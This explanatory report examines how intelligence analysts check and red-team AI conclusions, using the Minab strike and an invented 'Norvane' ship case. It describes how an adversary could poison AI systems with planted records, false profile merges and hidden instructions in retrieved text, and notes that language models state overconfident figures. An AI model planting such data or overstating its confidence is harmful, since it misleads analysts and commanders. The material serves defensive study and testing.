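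The company, which sells automated detection tools, attributes the outcome to the power of deepfakes and not to a failure of training, and concludes that armed forces urgently need such tools. On the published evidence, it's just as possible that the planners were short of time or that the scenario rewarded action. The experiment is a reasonable warning that experienced officers can be fooled even when they know some of the material is hostile, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

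### Rejecting a sound warning

People also reject correct machine output, which may have done as much damage in Minab as over-reliance. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a July CNN report based on three unnamed sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for records that needed re-verifying, and that commanders set these alerts aside. Two sources said that commanders did this for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

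Together, CNN's and Bloomberg's reports describe both errors in one operation. Some staff trusted Maven to give warnings it was not built to give, and commanders overrode warnings from another part of the system.

Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had updated their records of mobile and more threatening sites first. An alert about old data would therefore have appeared on a large share of the target list. The alert would have been accurate each time, but commanders could not have used it to tell which of the old records described a school. People learn to click past a warning that appears on most of what they read, which makes the commanders' decision easier to understand.

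Rejection has a cost even when the reviewer is careful. Suppose a system produces 1,000 conclusions, of which 50 are false.

| Reviewer | False conclusions accepted | True conclusions rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rejects 80% of the false and 5% of the true | 10 | about 48 | about 58 |
| Rejects half of everything | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The careful reviewer makes more mistakes in total than the one who accepts everything, because there are many more true conclusions than false ones, and so more chances to reject a true one by accident. The careful reviewer still does better if accepting a false conclusion does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a true one (47.5 ÷ 40). It surely does when the conclusion could lead to boarding a Chinese ship, but this is less obvious for a routine lead about a freight company. The reviewer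 who distrusts everything equally accepts more false conclusions than the careful one and also rejects more true ones.

A deceiver can also benefit from this kind of caution, because a service recently embarrassed by a chatbot may for a while be quicker to reject a true conclusion about Norvane.

### What helps a reviewer to check

Time is the most obvious need. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If a proper review of each record took half an hour, reviewing the list would have taken at least 500 hours, or more than 60 people working an eight-hour day. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff had once needed hours to prepare such a list, and that much of this work took several minutes in Maven. Because of the pressure to strike quickly, the military did not use the saved time to check the list. Some intelligence officials told CNN, in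 connection with the ship, that AI was also increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

A reviewer also needs the original material. Someone who receives only a paragraph about Norvane can judge whether it is plausible and well written, but a false paragraph may be both. A reviewer who also had the informant's own words would see that the claim about missile parts came from a dock worker. In the ship case, checking the underlying information was enough to stop the operation. A reviewer of the Minab target could have looked for hours without finding the 2019 remark, because it was in a different system.

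It is hard to make someone responsible for checking a machine's conclusions. Under American doctrine, commanders answer for the decision to strike, but they can choose whether to order "target vetting", a separate check on the intelligence behind a target. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, and that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. The Pentagon also had teams to reduce harm to civilians, but it had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

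Adding reviewers may not help much when each can assume that somebody else has checked. Suppose one reviewer who feels fully responsible catches half of all false conclusions. Three such reviewers, working independently, would miss only 12.5 percent. But if each relies on the others and catches only a tenth, together they would miss about 73 percent, more than the 50 percent that one responsible reviewer would miss alone. Formal challenge procedures are meant to prevent this by giving a particular person the job of doubting the conclusion.

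Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps. Either check might have caught the error in Minab. But staff who already expected Maven to notice outdated records will now sometimes be right, which could make them less likely to check for themselves. An adversary may also be able to edit a public map, so a government that wanted to protect a missile store could try to have it listed as a school.

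## How do analysts red-team a machine's conclusions, and does it work?

One form of red-teaming is assigning someone to doubt a machine's conclusion. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses the definition from NIST, the US standards institute, which says a red team is a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation so that the defenders can improve.

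In intelligence work that uses AI, "red-teaming" refers to two different jobs. System red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it fail. An intelligence service can do this before it starts using the system, and again whenever engineers change the models or connect new data. Analytic red-teaming means challenging one conclusion, such as "Norvane is carrying missile parts", including from the adversary's point of view.

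Red-teaming the system and checking an individual conclusion cannot replace each other. A system red team might discover that the matching software merges any two men who share a rare phone number, but that test would not show whether the number on Anton Markov's form is genuine. An analyst could settle that by finding out who really uses the number, but would learn nothing about the other merges in the database.

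Analytic red-teaming also needs a conclusion to challenge. If an adversary hides the missile parts so well that the system raises no alert, analysts have no report to challenge. An intelligence service can find that weakness only by testing the system with cases that ought to raise an alert.

### Challenging one conclusion

American law has required some analytic red-teaming since 2004, when Congress reformed the intelligence agencies after the September 11 attacks and the errors about Iraq's weapons. The reform led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which lists nine standards for analysis, including describing the quality of sources and considering alternative explanations. McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the directive does not explicitly mention technology. *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the CIA published in 2009, teaches 12 techniques,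 including a check on the quality of information, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and "red team analysis", in which analysts take the adversary's place.

The six steps below arrange established checks like these in an order that suits a machine's conclusion. No intelligence service is publicly known to use them in exactly this form. In this version of the Norvane case, the system starts with a 10 percent probability of missile parts and treats the three reports as independent. It also doubles the odds because the director appears to be a broker between parts suppliers and dock workers. The resulting probability is 93 percent.

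The analyst first traces each claim to its original report, which is possible only if the system has recorded where the claim came from. McMahon, a US government analyst, wants AI tools to cite their source documents, mark exact quotations and separate facts from descriptions. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way up a one-way street. A tool that writes only that he "drove evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. For Norvane, tracing shows that the news item came from the customs document, and that the informant saw long crates but relied on a dock worker's account of their contents.

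Next, the analyst groups the sources by common origin or controller. The customs document and the news item form one group and the informant another, leaving two independent reports instead of three, so the probability falls to 78 percent. A shared controller is harder to spot than a shared origin because no document cites it. If Norvane's home government told the informant what to say, all three sources belong in one group.

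The third step is to undo the merges the conclusion depends on. With Markov and Markoff separated, the broker disappears and the probability drops to 64 percent. Software can find such merges by splitting each merged profile in turn and recording which splits change the ranking.

The analyst then removes one source group at a time and reruns the system. When the analyst removes either the customs group or the informant, the probability is 31 percent, so the conclusion depends on both. The analyst also has to remove everything derived from a source, including older assessments that relied on it, or the source's claims will still reach the system. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, it is better to run the system several times both with and without each group.

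This test detects conclusions that depend on a single channel, but it can miss a coordinated deception. If an adversary planted three reports that seemed independent, removing any one of them would still leave the probability at 64 percent, so the conclusion would look robust.

In the fifth step, the analyst therefore adds a deception hypothesis. As before, the analyst gives a planted story a starting probability of 5 percent and assumes that a deceiver would manage to place all the reports 90 percent of the time. The probabilities are now 45 percent for missile parts, 24 percent for ordinary cargo and 31 percent for ordinary cargo with a planted story.

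Finally, the analyst asks for specific evidence that the adversary could not easily control, such as readings from the hidden sensor beside the road to the quay.

| Stage of the challenge | Probability of missile parts |
|---|---|
| System's original answer | 93% |
| Claims traced and sources grouped | 78% |
| Markov and Markoff separated | 64% |
| Either source group removed | 31% |
| Both groups restored, deception hypothesis added | 45% |
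| Positive sensor reading | 93% |
| Negative sensor reading | 15% |

Adding the deception hypothesis lowers the probability of missile parts to 45 percent, so "probably" is no longer a fair description. That figure hardly helps a commander who must decide whether to board the ship, but the sensor reading changes the answer decisively. A positive reading happens to return the probability to the system's original 93 percent, but the figure now depends on evidence that whoever planted the documents had no access to.

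The desk work in the earlier steps was still useful. At 93 percent, few people would have asked for a sensor reading at all.

### Four checklists for deception

Analysts can use checklists to decide how seriously to take the possibility of deception. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits a set of four to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* recommends using them whenever a source may have a reason to deceive.

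| Checklist | Main questions | Applied to Norvane |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | What would the deceiver gain or lose? Does it control a channel to us? Does it have the skill and resources? | The home government stamps the customs forms and might enjoy a false accusation |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has it done this before, and does this case fit the pattern? | Earlier false cargo declarations would count |
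| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could it control or feed the source? How does the source know? | The informant relies on a dock worker whom the government could reach |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Is each link from the event to the report sound? Do other sources agree? Is anything missing? | Nobody has reported extra guards on the quay |

Answering yes to the questions about motive, opportunity and means is weak evidence of deception, because a hostile government nearly always has all three, whether or not it is lying. If it has them in every case of deception and in 90 percent of other cases, three yeses multiply the odds of deception by only 1.1 and raise a 5 percent probability to about 5.5 percent. A no can be much more useful. If the government had no way to reach the road sensor, the analyst can practically rule out deception through that channel.

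An adversary's past practice can mislead analysts too, because an intelligence service's files contain only the deceptions it discovered. An adversary with no deceptions on file may be better at hiding them.

An analyst who questions an AI system's conclusion has to ask about the software as well as the informant. A deceiver may have written a web page that the system retrieved, or a company form that led it to join two profiles. Because forgery is now cheap, asking whether an opponent has the "means" to deceive rules out few of them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether the four checklists help analysts detect deception.

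### What a test of 50 analysts found

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has received more testing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, first took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The others could use any method they liked.

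All 50 analysts worked on the same puzzle. A government has captured a man who belongs to one of four tribes, which make up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the local population. The analysts knew how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these traits the man had. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belongs to the second-largest tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

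Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the right tribe (36 percent), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 percent). Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. With groups this small, ACH could have done anything from reducing accuracy by about 24 percentage points to improving it by 29, so the experiment doesn't prove that the method is useless, but it doesn't support the belief that half a day's training makes analysts more accurate.

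The written protocols suggest where ACH went wrong. Only 12 percent of the analysts using it considered the size of each tribe, compared with 52 percent of the others. ACH's instructions don't cover starting probabilities. In the Norvane case, the same omission would mean treating a planted story and ordinary cargo as equally likely at the start, although their starting probabilities are 5 percent and 85 percent. Most analysts also ignored the rule to count only the evidence against each explanation, and just one of the 25 scored the evidence consistently.

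The analysts then gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it by 61 percent. Part of the gain from averaging would have appeared even with random numbers.

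ACH improved some habits. Sixty percent of the analysts who used it tested how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions or evidence, compared with 4 percent of the others. This supports requiring analysts to remove source groups, since very few will do it unprompted.

None of this measured resistance to deception. The analysts were told that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they could treat everything he said as accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier evaluations had also assumed perfectly accurate evidence. Their own experiment, with 227 participants, came closer to intelligence work by using sources of varying reliability, but an unreliable source doesn't coordinate its mistakes with other sources, as a deceptive one might.

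A 2016 RAND review found that American intelligence agencies had done little to evaluate structured analytic techniques. In its small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Covering a wider range should make reports less likely to leave out deception altogether, but it doesn't show that their leading conclusions are right more often.

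### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Devil's advocacy is simpler than ACH. Someone builds the best possible case against the group's view, whether or not they believe it. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of this technique and of dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, as Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis had in 1990. But most participants in the experiments were students, and the case studies of working managers supported dialectical inquiry. The studies were usually about business planning, where nobody had arranged the evidence to mislead the group.

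Devil's advocacy also takes time. In an experiment with 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that it produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but that the groups needed longer to finish their plans (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*).

An assigned critic seems to be less useful than a colleague who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recalls comparing genuine dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view the group didn't know, one known to agree privately with the majority, and one known to believe the case she had been asked to make. Groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates, even the one who believed her case.

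Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy.

For Norvane, this suggests choosing a challenger who already thinks the crates contain gearboxes, if the service employs one. A manager could also ask two analysts to reach separate conclusions from the original reports before either sees the machine's answer, so that any disagreement between them is genuine.

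### When the red team is wrong

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed three panels of outside experts to use the agency's secret material and write their own estimates of Soviet forces, an exercise that became known as Team B. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and concluded that the CIA had seriously underestimated them. The panel had some reason for concern, because American estimates in the 1960s of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build had been too low.

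But several of its own judgements were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was around 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have done so in secret, given how much effort the panel thought the Soviets had put into this. Analysts made the same mistake about Iraq's mobile factories a quarter of a century later, when they took failed searches as a sign that the factories were well hidden.

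The panel's members had been chosen partly because they took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. Their dissent was therefore genuine, but they were also likely to err in one direction. Analysts need to question a red team's sources and look for evidence that could disprove its conclusion, just as they would for the conclusion it challenges.

For some suspicions, such evidence never appears. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers thought Moscow had sent him to deceive them, and the agency held him in harsh confinement for about three years without getting a confession. It eventually accepted him as a genuine defector, though some of its officers never did. They saw his mistakes as signs of a false story, but they could also have seen a story without mistakes as a sign of good preparation.

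A service can guard against endless suspicion by recording how often its red team objects to true conclusions as well as false ones. If 5 percent of a system's conclusions are false, and the team objects to 90 percent of the false ones and 60 percent of the true ones, an objection raises the probability that a conclusion is false only from 5 to 7 percent. If the team still objects to 90 percent of the false ones but only 10 percent of the true ones, an objection raises that probability to 32 percent.

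The service can also ask a challenger to say in advance what would settle the matter. For example, a challenger who suspects that the informant is under control can predict that he will confirm the invented crate, and the informant's handler can test that. Without a testable prediction, the suspicion can remain unresolved indefinitely.

### Planting false records on purpose

An intelligence service can measure how vulnerable it is to deception by planting false records in a copy of its system and tracking how far each one gets. This is a form of system red-teaming that also tests the analysts who read the output. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. No service is publicly known to test a fusion system this way.

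The table gives invented results for 200 seeded records.

| Stage | Records that get this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the test copy | 200 | – |
| Became a claim or link | 160 | 80% |
| Joined a genuine profile | 64 | 40% |
| Changed the leading explanation | 16 | 25% |
| Reached the draft's main conclusion | 12 | 75% |
| Got past the analyst | 9 | 75% |

Overall, 4.5 percent of the false records passed every stage. Halving the share that passes any one stage would halve the final number, so the service can start with whichever stage is easiest to tighten. The analysts stopped only three of the 12 false conclusions that reached them, which suggests that they relied too much on the draft or could not see the original records.

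Adding true records that look as odd as the false ones would show whether the defences can tell the two apart. If only nine of 200 such records also got through, the system would be discarding records because they are strange, not because it detects deception.

The result is uncertain because 200 is a small sample. With nine survivors, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent. Even if none had survived, it could be as high as 1.5 percent. These ranges also apply only to records like the ones in the test. A real adversary may plant groups of records that confirm one another, which testers can also try, and may use methods the testers did not think of.

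The testers must be able to remove every seeded record afterwards. The Curveball case showed how easily a known fabrication can return to finished intelligence when the warning is stored somewhere else. Testing on a separate copy of the system is therefore safer than using the live one, though analysts may behave differently if they realise they are being tested. INSS, the Israeli institute that published the memorandum on data poisoning, recommends exercises that examine how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. The memorandum's summary does not describe an agency that has run such an exercise.

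### What official programmes have tested

The Pentagon's main public effort to red-team battlefield AI is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or under well-controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

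DARPA wants to build a model red team that can attack AI-controlled vehicles under realistic conditions. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the 24-month programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, similar exercises with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that testers will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to see how much an attacker's access matters. They must also consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has ordinary cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras.

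DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. It asked for full proposals by May 2025, and companies were still announcing contracts a year later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

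SABER's results will probably be more relevant to hiding a vehicle from a drone than to planting a customs form. But its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that he thinks red-teaming has concentrated too much on the model, when an adversary can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links. His point applies to intelligence systems too. In the Norvane case, a red team that tested only the language model would have missed the false merge, because the model summarised the merged profile correctly.

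Testing the model is still the more common practice. In January 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office reported on an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three language models for military medicine. They produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. That count does not measure how often a doctor would have met one of these faults or been misled by it.

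Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming of generative AI in 2024 and found little agreement about what it should cover, who should do it or what should happen after a failure. They warned that it could become "security theater". NIST's classification of attacks on AI, updated in March 2025, provides a common vocabulary. It now covers planted training data and hidden instructions in retrieved text as well as altered images, so a test plan based on it is less likely to overlook a known type of attack. But testing every category doesn't by itself measure how well a system resists any of them.

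### A second model as the challenger

A language model can argue against a conclusion in seconds, which makes it an attractive replacement for a human red team. People already use chatbots in this kind of work. In *Red Teaming*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) analysed the messages that participants sent to an AI tool while judging and revising ideas for attacks on an adversary. The participants used the tool to gather information and to generate and evaluate ideas. The study does not show whether the tool improved their judgement.

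A second model is an independent challenger only if its errors have different causes from the first model's. Suppose 50 of the first model's 1,000 conclusions are false. A challenger that independently catches 80 percent of the false ones leaves 10. If 25 of the 50 come from a cause that both models share, and the challenger misses all of these but catches 80 percent of the other 25, 30 are left.

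Models from different companies are similar in many ways because developers train them on much of the same public text. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. When someone is trying to deceive the models, shared evidence may matter even more than shared training, because one planted page can fool every model that reads it.

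Giving the challenger different documents may therefore be more useful than choosing a different challenger. A service could give one model only the informant's original account and another only the customs documents, and show neither model the first system's answer. If only the model with the customs documents concludes that Norvane is carrying missile parts, the analyst knows which source to investigate. The service could even use the same model for both sets of documents, though it would have the same training errors each time.

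A model told to attack a conclusion is also a kind of devil's advocate. It will usually find objections whether or not the conclusion is sound. Nemeth's results may not apply to it, since assigned critics may be weak partly because people know they are playing a role. But an analyst could easily dismiss the model's objections because it was told to make them. The remedy is to keep score, as the service must with a human red team, using past cases where it now knows the truth.

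The model is most reliable on narrower tasks, such as finding passages whose shared wording may reveal a common origin, or listing the reports that would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. A person can check both answers against the documents.

### Choosing what to challenge

If the full procedure takes four hours and a system produces 40 conclusions a day, challenging all of them would take 20 analysts working eight-hour days. If only two of the 40 could lead somebody to board a ship or launch a strike, one analyst could challenge both.

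Software can shorten the work by grouping sources that share text, splitting merged profiles and testing the conclusion without each source group before anyone asks. The conclusion can then reach an analyst with a note that it depends on, for example, one phone number. People would still have to judge who controls a source and find new evidence, which is slow. In the Norvane case, the service might have to hide the road sensor weeks before the ship arrives.

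A commander with ten minutes to decide therefore can't expect much from a challenge that starts only then. The service can do better by preparing in peacetime for the decisions it expects to face, tracing old target records and deciding which evidence would be hard to fake. When there is no time for a challenge, the commander has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting on an unchallenged conclusion. Waiting is less risky with a ship on a three-week voyage, which can usually be boarded the next day, than with a missile launcher, which may be gone in an hour.

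Challenging only the most consequential conclusions also lets an adversary who guesses the threshold plant minor claims that escape red-teaming, such as a shared phone number or a director's old address. The system may later build an important conclusion on them. Red-teaming a small random sample of routine conclusions would make this tactic riskier for the adversary and let the service estimate how many false conclusions had gone unquestioned.

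## How should confidence in a machine's conclusion be reported?

Suppose the Norvane analyst has challenged the system's conclusion and now has to report it. The screen still shows "confidence: 96%" beside the director's merged profile. This figure only concerns whether two company records describe the same man, but a hurried official might take it to mean that the ship is almost certainly carrying missile parts, or that the evidence is excellent.

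### Scores, likelihoods and confidence ratings

The 96 percent is a model score, and it depends on the assumption that nobody has been planting shared phone numbers.

Likelihood is the stated probability that a judgement is true. In the earlier example, where planting was common, the same agreement gave only a 2.5 percent chance that Markov and Markoff were the same man. An analyst who has seen the shared number and considers the two situations equally probable should put the likelihood halfway between the two resulting probabilities, at about 49 percent. The software's score is nearly twice that, even though the software followed its rule exactly.

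Analytic confidence is an analyst's rating of how well founded a judgement is. Suppose Norvane's ships have split their last 200 visits evenly between two quays. An analyst who puts the chance of the north quay next time at 50 percent can have high confidence in that figure, because one more visit would hardly change it. The 49 percent for Markov and Markoff deserves low confidence, because one call to the phone company could move it close to 0 or 100.

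Likelihood and analytic confidence are different but not independent. In a paper written around 2019, researchers at National Intelligence University (2024) give the example of an analyst who says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then reports low confidence. They call this nonsensical because weak evidence cannot support near certainty.

### What the American and British rules require

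American analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. The directive gives a range of probabilities for each of seven terms for likelihood. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the government described in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

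| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
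| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

After the red-team challenge, the estimated probability that the ship was carrying missile parts was about 45 percent. That is on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" on the American scale, but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. An official who reads "unlikely" may leave the ship alone, while one who reads "realistic possibility" may prepare to board it, even though both terms describe the same estimate.

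Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that Norvane is probably carrying missile parts" would break this rule. The rule followed complaints from senior readers who could not tell what such sentences meant.

Using two sentences still doesn't explain what "high confidence" means. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used the phrase without defining it. Researchers at National Intelligence University found that agencies later agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on the criteria for them, and that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". All the agencies looked mainly at the quality of sources, and only some also considered the potential for deception. A reader who sees "moderate confidence" therefore can't tell whether the analysts considered that the evidence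 might have been planted. The researchers suggested that the agencies consider replacing confidence levels altogether.

The British guidance is a little more explicit. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* says probability reflects how likely a statement is to be true, while analytical confidence reflects how sound and stable the assessment is. The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, from Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also ask analysts to name indicators and collection opportunities that would change their uncertainty. For Norvane, analysts would name the hidden road sensor.

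ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the American rules for describing sources. Analysts must cite the most original usable source, which would be the customs document rather than the news item that copied it. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict one another. In a good statement, the analyst would tell the reader that Norvane's three reports come from two source groups.

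Both directives list "possible denial and deception" among the factors that a description of a source can include, but neither requires analysts to test for deception. Directive 206 also lets agencies send out an urgent assessment without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days, by which time the Norvane ship could have unloaded and left.

### Rules written for AI

In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of American intelligence directives showed no newer edition of Directive 203 or 206. The list omits ODNI's 2022 technical amendments to Directive 203, which concerned an ombuds for complaints, so it could also be missing other small changes.

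The rules address AI mainly in ICS 206-01, a supplement to Directive 206 that ODNI signed in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the supplement covers how to cite AI services and AI-generated reporting that draw on public or commercial information. According to a guide by Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail, such as the model version, prompt, training data and accuracy rate, for a reader to judge what the tool contributed.

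According to the guide, the supplement treats an AI tool as a source. This helps with disclosure, but a reader could easily count the tool as extra evidence. A model that has been given only the customs document has no information about the cargo beyond what the document contains.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, known as Directive 505, defines AI broadly enough to include matching software as well as chatbots. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on AI models, including minimum standards for documenting synthetic training data, and to review the policies every year.

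In his 2024 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon proposed adding a paragraph on generative AI to Directive 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He based the proposal on what a tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine standards for analysis. For instance, if a tool proposes an alternative explanation, its output should also include the reasons it rated that explanation less persuasive, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. McMahon set out these requirements for future tests and did not report whether any existing tool meets them.

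His paragraph would not have helped with Markov and Markoff, because the false merge happened during the bulk processing of data, before any analyst had a judgement to explain. He limited the paragraph to analysts' judgements and left out bulk processing, partly because analysts may not know when software has processed the material they use.

### Grading a source with a letter and a number

Many services in NATO countries give each report a two-part grade. A letter rates the source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and a number rates the information, from 1 for "confirmed by other sources" to 5 for improbable. An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge the source or the information, respectively. The Norvane informant's account might get a B3, meaning he is usually reliable and his claim is possibly true.

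In 2019 Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how analysts make judgements, argued that such scales hide subjective opinion without improving it. Two officers can understand "usually reliable" differently, and a source may be reliable about ships but not about missiles. Irwin and Mandel recommended that officers work with the people who collected the information to estimate a numerical probability that it is accurate, and revise the estimate when new information arrives. Regular revision might have helped in the Curveball affair, where a known fabricator's report stayed in use.

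Deception makes the grades even less reliable. An adversary who plants the same story in three places can earn it a 1, because other sources seem to confirm it. He can also let an agent report accurately for years so that the agent earns an A. A numerical probability has the same weakness if officers base it only on the agent's record, though it does show how much weight that record carries.

### Calibration assumes that nobody chose the cases

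A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with how often its conclusions prove true. For example, if the matching software gives 1,000 matches a score of 96 percent and investigators find that 960 are correct, the score is perfectly calibrated for those matches.

Human analysts can do well by this standard too. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration. The analysts erred mostly by being less certain than their record justified.

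Past calibration is a guide to future accuracy only if the new cases resemble the old ones. If an adversary creates 100 false matches that also score 96 percent, only 960 of 1,100 matches are correct, or 87 percent. The service could notice the drop and adjust the scores. But an adversary who cares only about Norvane needs just one false match, which leaves 960 of 1,001 correct, or 95.9 percent. The software would still pass its calibration check despite being wrong about Norvane.

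Cases also change for innocent reasons. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data. Regular testing can catch this decline because it affects many cases, but a single case that somebody has chosen may not show up in the totals.

Measuring calibration requires a record of past judgements. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by people who build AI-based intelligence programmes, recommends storing every judgement as the analyst made it and scoring it once the outcome is known. They admit that they have yet to show long-term results, and they have a commercial interest in the idea. Their proposal would still show which analysts are regularly overconfident.

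Deception can corrupt the score as well as the judgement. If the service reports a 90 percent chance of gearboxes, and the only later evidence is a delivery receipt from Norvane's home government, it will record its judgement as correct even if the receipt is false. More complete deception will therefore make the service appear better calibrated.

A statistical method called conformal prediction appears to avoid these problems. It replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the true one at least a chosen percentage of the time, however poor the underlying model is. For freight companies, an engineer could take 99 past cases with known answers and have the system score how odd the true explanation looked in each. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as a limit. For Norvane, the system lists every explanation that scores no higher than that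 limit.

The guarantee holds if the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally probable. The oddness score of the true explanation for Norvane is then equally likely to take any rank from lowest to highest, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the true explanation on the list.

An adversary who arranges the evidence breaks exchangeability. If he makes the true explanation look odder than it did in any honest case, it will be missing from the list. Calibration similarly depends on new cases resembling past ones. In 2023 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the cases depart from exchangeability. That is useful when data drift slowly, but a service would need to know how far an adversary had changed the evidence to say how much of the guarantee remained.

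### How well language models state their own confidence

A language model can give a percentage for its confidence in an answer when asked, but it produces that percentage in the same way as the rest of its text. In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and asked leading models to rate their confidence in each answer. The models answered few questions correctly but usually reported high confidence, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was typically more than 70 percentage points.

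Developers have since replaced those models, and the test was unusually harsh. Its makers had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so even a model with good calibration on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. An adversary does something similar when he looks for cases that a system gets wrong. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, suggested that models are overconfident partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training models to score well also trains them to guess.

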